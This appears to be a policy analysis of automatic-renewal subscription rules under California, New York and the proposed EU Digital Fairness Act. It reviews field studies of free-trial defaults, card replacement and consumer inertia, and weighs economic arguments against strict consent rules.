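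The two states' notice windows can conflict, depending on the company's cancellation deadline. If an annual customer can cancel until the day of the renewal, the California and New York windows coincide. If the deadline is 20 days before the renewal, New York's window moves to between 35 and 65 days before the renewal, and one notice can satisfy both states only if the company sends it 35 to 45 days ahead. If the deadline is more than 30 days before the renewal, the windows don't overlap, and the company has to send two notices unless it gives customers longer to cancel.

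## What field studies show about trials, renewal and forgetting

California and New York let a company charge a customer when her free trial ends unless she cancels, while Article 20 of the Digital Fairness Act would make the company ask her first. Economists have compared these two defaults among newspaper readers. Others have studied subscribers whose payment cards were replaced, to see how many leave when staying requires action. Both studies recorded actual behaviour, while the Fitness Check's figures rely mostly on what people reported.

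### A newspaper tests both defaults

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment at a large, unnamed European daily newspaper. Between May and August 2018, the newspaper showed trial offers to 1.4 million new readers who had used up their free articles or clicked on one reserved for subscribers. Each reader was randomly assigned to see either a trial that renewed automatically or one that ended by itself. The economists then tracked subscriptions until April 2020.

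Readers in both groups had to enter payment details before the trial. After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. Readers whose trial ended automatically got an email about five days beforehand with a one-click renewal link. This is close to what Article 20 would require. Readers with automatic renewal had to cancel by phone, letter, email or a contact page.

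The trials also differed in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). A technical error spoiled one of the eight combinations, a free two-week trial that ended automatically, so the economists left it out of their main results.

Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35%, and only about half as many took the trial itself. But those who took the trial with automatic renewal were far more likely to stay subscribed. In the first months after the trial, the group offered automatic renewal had 20% to 38% more subscribed days than the other group. This lead shrank as people cancelled, and after about a year the other group was ahead.

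About two in 1,000 readers took a trial offer if the trial ended by itself, and about one in 1,000 if it renewed automatically. On an average day in the next 20 months, fewer than one in 1,000 was a subscriber under either default, though the two rates differed.

| Per million readers offered a trial | Trial ends by itself | Trial renews automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Took the trial during the trial period | 2,010 | 980 |
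| Took any subscription during that period | 3,440 | 2,240 |
| Subscribed on an average day in the next 20 months | 750 | 730 |
| Total revenue | €278,000 | €300,000 |

(These are simple averages for the three pairs of offers that differed only in the default. The last two rows include people who joined later or through another offer, and a few of them may still have been in a trial.)

Automatic renewal therefore brought in slightly more money from about the same number of subscribers. Using their own weighting, the economists estimated the difference at 2.5 cents per reader, but after 16 months it was too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the difference came from the two-week trials that cost €0.99. For four-week trials, revenue was about 30 cents per reader under both defaults.

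The two defaults also differed in who paid. At least 23% of those who took automatic renewal were still subscribed a month after the trial only because they had not cancelled. This share fell to 7% after six months and to about zero after a year. Many of them got little for their money. Among 85 people still subscribed after a two-week trial with automatic renewal, more than half did not visit the website in the following two weeks.

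Someone who no longer wanted the subscription had an estimated 86% chance of failing to cancel in any given month. If that chance stays constant, a reader who makes one unwanted payment will on average make about seven in all, totalling roughly €230.

### Why some readers avoid automatic renewal

Suppose Marta would enjoy a free month of the newspaper but would not pay €19.99 for another, and she knows that she tends to forget deadlines. She can safely accept a trial that ends by itself, since it costs her nothing. If the trial renews automatically, she could end up paying far more than the free month is worth to her, and she can protect herself by refusing the offer.

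Miller and colleagues estimate that 46% of readers are prone to leaving unwanted subscriptions running, and that about 92% of these readers know this about themselves. Automatic renewal discouraged sign-ups about as much as a €4 increase in the trial price would have.

Readers who wrongly expect to cancel on time make up only about 4% of the population in this model. But they sign up more readily than people who know they are forgetful, and they stay longer than people who cancel promptly, so they make up as many as 20% of automatic-renewal subscribers in the first months at full price. A company that looks only at its existing customers will greatly overestimate how many people are unaware of the risk of forgetting to cancel.

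The estimate of how many people foresee their own forgetting depends heavily on the model. An earlier version of the paper (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) put the share of forgetful readers who did not expect to forget at up to 41%, compared with 8% in the current version. The fall in sign-ups is firmer evidence because it comes directly from comparing randomly assigned groups.

Readers also need to understand an offer before they can avoid it. The economists showed the newspaper's offers to 101 people online, and 98 correctly identified whether the trial would renew. Many shoppers who pressed Amazon's "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery" button had much less chance to protect themselves. The newspaper also had a good reputation and hoped to keep its readers for years, so it would care more about scaring away future subscribers than a trader who expects to sell to each customer only once.

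### What happens when a payment card is replaced

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied existing subscribers to ten large services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. They used American card payments from August 2017 to December 2021.

When a subscriber's card expires or she loses it, she usually has to give the subscription company her new card details, or the payments stop. Replacing a card therefore briefly turns an automatic renewal into one that requires action, and the timing of the replacement usually has nothing to do with how much she likes the service.

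The economists linked each new card to the old one through the customer's account. They selected accounts whose card had changed exactly once, 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer joined a service. They also required some spending in every month, so they would not mistake an abandoned card for a cancelled subscription. This left about 635,000 combinations of an account and a service.

Services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Some customers might have moved the payment to another card, but spending on groceries and petrol fully recovered after the replacement, so people do not seem to have stopped using the account.

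To estimate the effect on revenue, the economists built two models to predict what would happen if customers made an active choice every month. In one, people forget about their subscriptions and consider cancelling only in some months. In the other, they always pay attention but are put off by the expense or effort of cancelling.

In the first model, customers considered cancelling in an average of only 18% of months. Their inattention increased sellers' revenue by an average of 87%, ranging from 14% to 230% across the ten services. For the most affected service, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months instead of 3.9. At a hypothetical price of €10 a month, the average subscriber would pay €142 instead of €39. In the second model, the average revenue increase was 120%.

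Einav and colleagues assume that the same people would subscribe at the same prices whatever the default, so their estimates do not mean that a law requiring consent would halve sellers' revenue. This assumption matters because, in the newspaper experiment, automatic renewal also kept people subscribed for longer but drove away so many readers that revenue barely changed.

People in financial difficulty may lose more than their share to forgotten subscriptions. About 1.4% of the cardholders had used their card for a cash advance, which is an expensive way to borrow but only a rough sign of financial trouble. For them, the ratio of revenue with inattention to revenue without it was 75% larger on average.

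### Would reminders and buttons work?

No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested reminders before an automatic renewal, even though the European proposal and several American states rely on them. Neither of the two studies above tested such a reminder. The newspaper's emails told readers that their trial would end unless they acted, whereas a renewal reminder tells customers that their subscription will continue unless they cancel.

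Research on mobile phone customers suggests that a message from their provider can prompt them to cancel. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Reme, Røhr and Sæthre in which customers who were notified of a coming change to their plan became more likely to cancel, even if their price was about to fall. In an experiment by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, a phone company contacted customers to try to keep them, but more of them left. The messages may have reminded them how little they used their phones.

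The card study gives a rough upper limit on what reminders could achieve. If customers had to make an active choice every six months, the extra revenue from inattention would fall by an estimated 45%. For every €100 that attentive customers would have paid, sellers would get about €148 instead of €187. A reminder every six months could match that reduction only if every customer read it and acted on it at once, and a yearly reminder would have a smaller effect.

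Some people stay subscribed because they forget to cancel, which a reminder can help with, and others because cancelling takes a long phone call, which a cancellation button can replace. Einav and colleagues think forgetting is probably more important, but their data cannot separate it from the difficulty of cancelling. They also cite a Danish finding that subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel if a payment had been rejected. This fits both explanations, because a rejected payment draws attention to the subscription and may also end it without a phone call.

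The newspaper study also points to forgetting. Its model puts the cost of cancelling at only about 22 cents, even though readers had no cancellation button. But the model treats readers who keep putting off an unpleasant phone call as inactive, just like those who have forgotten. A button might help readers who put off the call more than the 22-cent estimate suggests.

### The economic case against strict rules

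Some economists and advisers argue that strict rules would lead to fewer trials, higher prices and less convenience. A comment on the planned Act on Mondaq, a website for professional advice, says that a company's design choices can reflect legitimate conflicts between what consumers and businesses need. Its authors draw on their work as regulators and advisers in similar cases and have a professional interest in how authorities judge such cases, so the comment is advocacy. The concern about strict rules is still reasonable, and the field evidence can at least partly test it.

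Companies earn money from trials partly because some people forget to cancel, so they might offer fewer or shorter trials if they had to ask customers before charging them. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes two opposing incentives. A longer trial gives customers more time to forget the deadline, which benefits the company, but customers who expect to forget find a long trial less attractive. The paper predicts that companies would shorten trials if cancelling became easier.

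The newspaper would have had little reason to do so under a consent rule. Among the €0.99 trials that ended by themselves, the four-week version earned 30 cents per reader and the two-week version 24 cents. This is only one comparison, and the difference could be partly chance. More importantly, twice as many readers took a trial when it ended by itself. The German publishers who fear for their revenue may therefore be underestimating how many new readers a safer trial would attract.

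Even if that is true, publishers may not switch without a law, partly because automatic renewal looks better in their own statistics. People who took a trial were about 13 times as likely to go on to pay for at least a month if it renewed automatically, but this figure leaves out readers who never signed up. Automatic renewal also brings in money sooner, and many publishers would still earn slightly more from it. When the economists simulated choosing the default for each reader, 79% of readers got automatic renewal if the aim was to maximise revenue, compared with 11% if the aim was to have as many subscribers as possible.

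A consent rule could raise or lower prices. Forgetful customers may be subsidising everyone else, in which case companies would charge more once they lost that income. At the newspaper, a price increase of about 8%, or just under €3 on the full monthly price, would have covered the difference in revenue if it had driven nobody away. A service that gets most of its revenue from forgotten subscriptions could not recover its losses so easily.

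But automatic renewal can also keep prices high. Ericson's *When Consumers Do Not Make an Active Decision* points out that the default changes how strongly existing customers respond to price, and therefore what companies charge. The newspaper's subscribers reacted little when their monthly price rose from €19.99 to €34.99. Customers who had to agree to a renewal would see the new price and could refuse it, which would give the company a reason to keep it down. Neither field study measured how companies would change their prices under a new law.

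The convenience argument is strongest for people who value the service. According to Miller and colleagues, the readers they expected to be the newspaper's heaviest users preferred automatic renewal. Some people also lose a subscription they want when they have to act to keep it. Of the people in the card data who stopped paying for at least two months, about 20% later came back. They may have changed their minds, but some had probably just put off entering their new card details.

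This is a good reason not to require consent every month, and Einav and colleagues doubt that doing so would be best. But it does little to justify letting trials turn into paid contracts automatically, because a customer has to answer only once and can then choose automatic renewal. For later renewals, they suggest that companies might need consent only from customers who have not used a digital service for some time. Heavy users would not be asked, while someone who had not opened the app for ten months would stop paying unless they agreed to renew. The rule would work badly for background services such as online backup.
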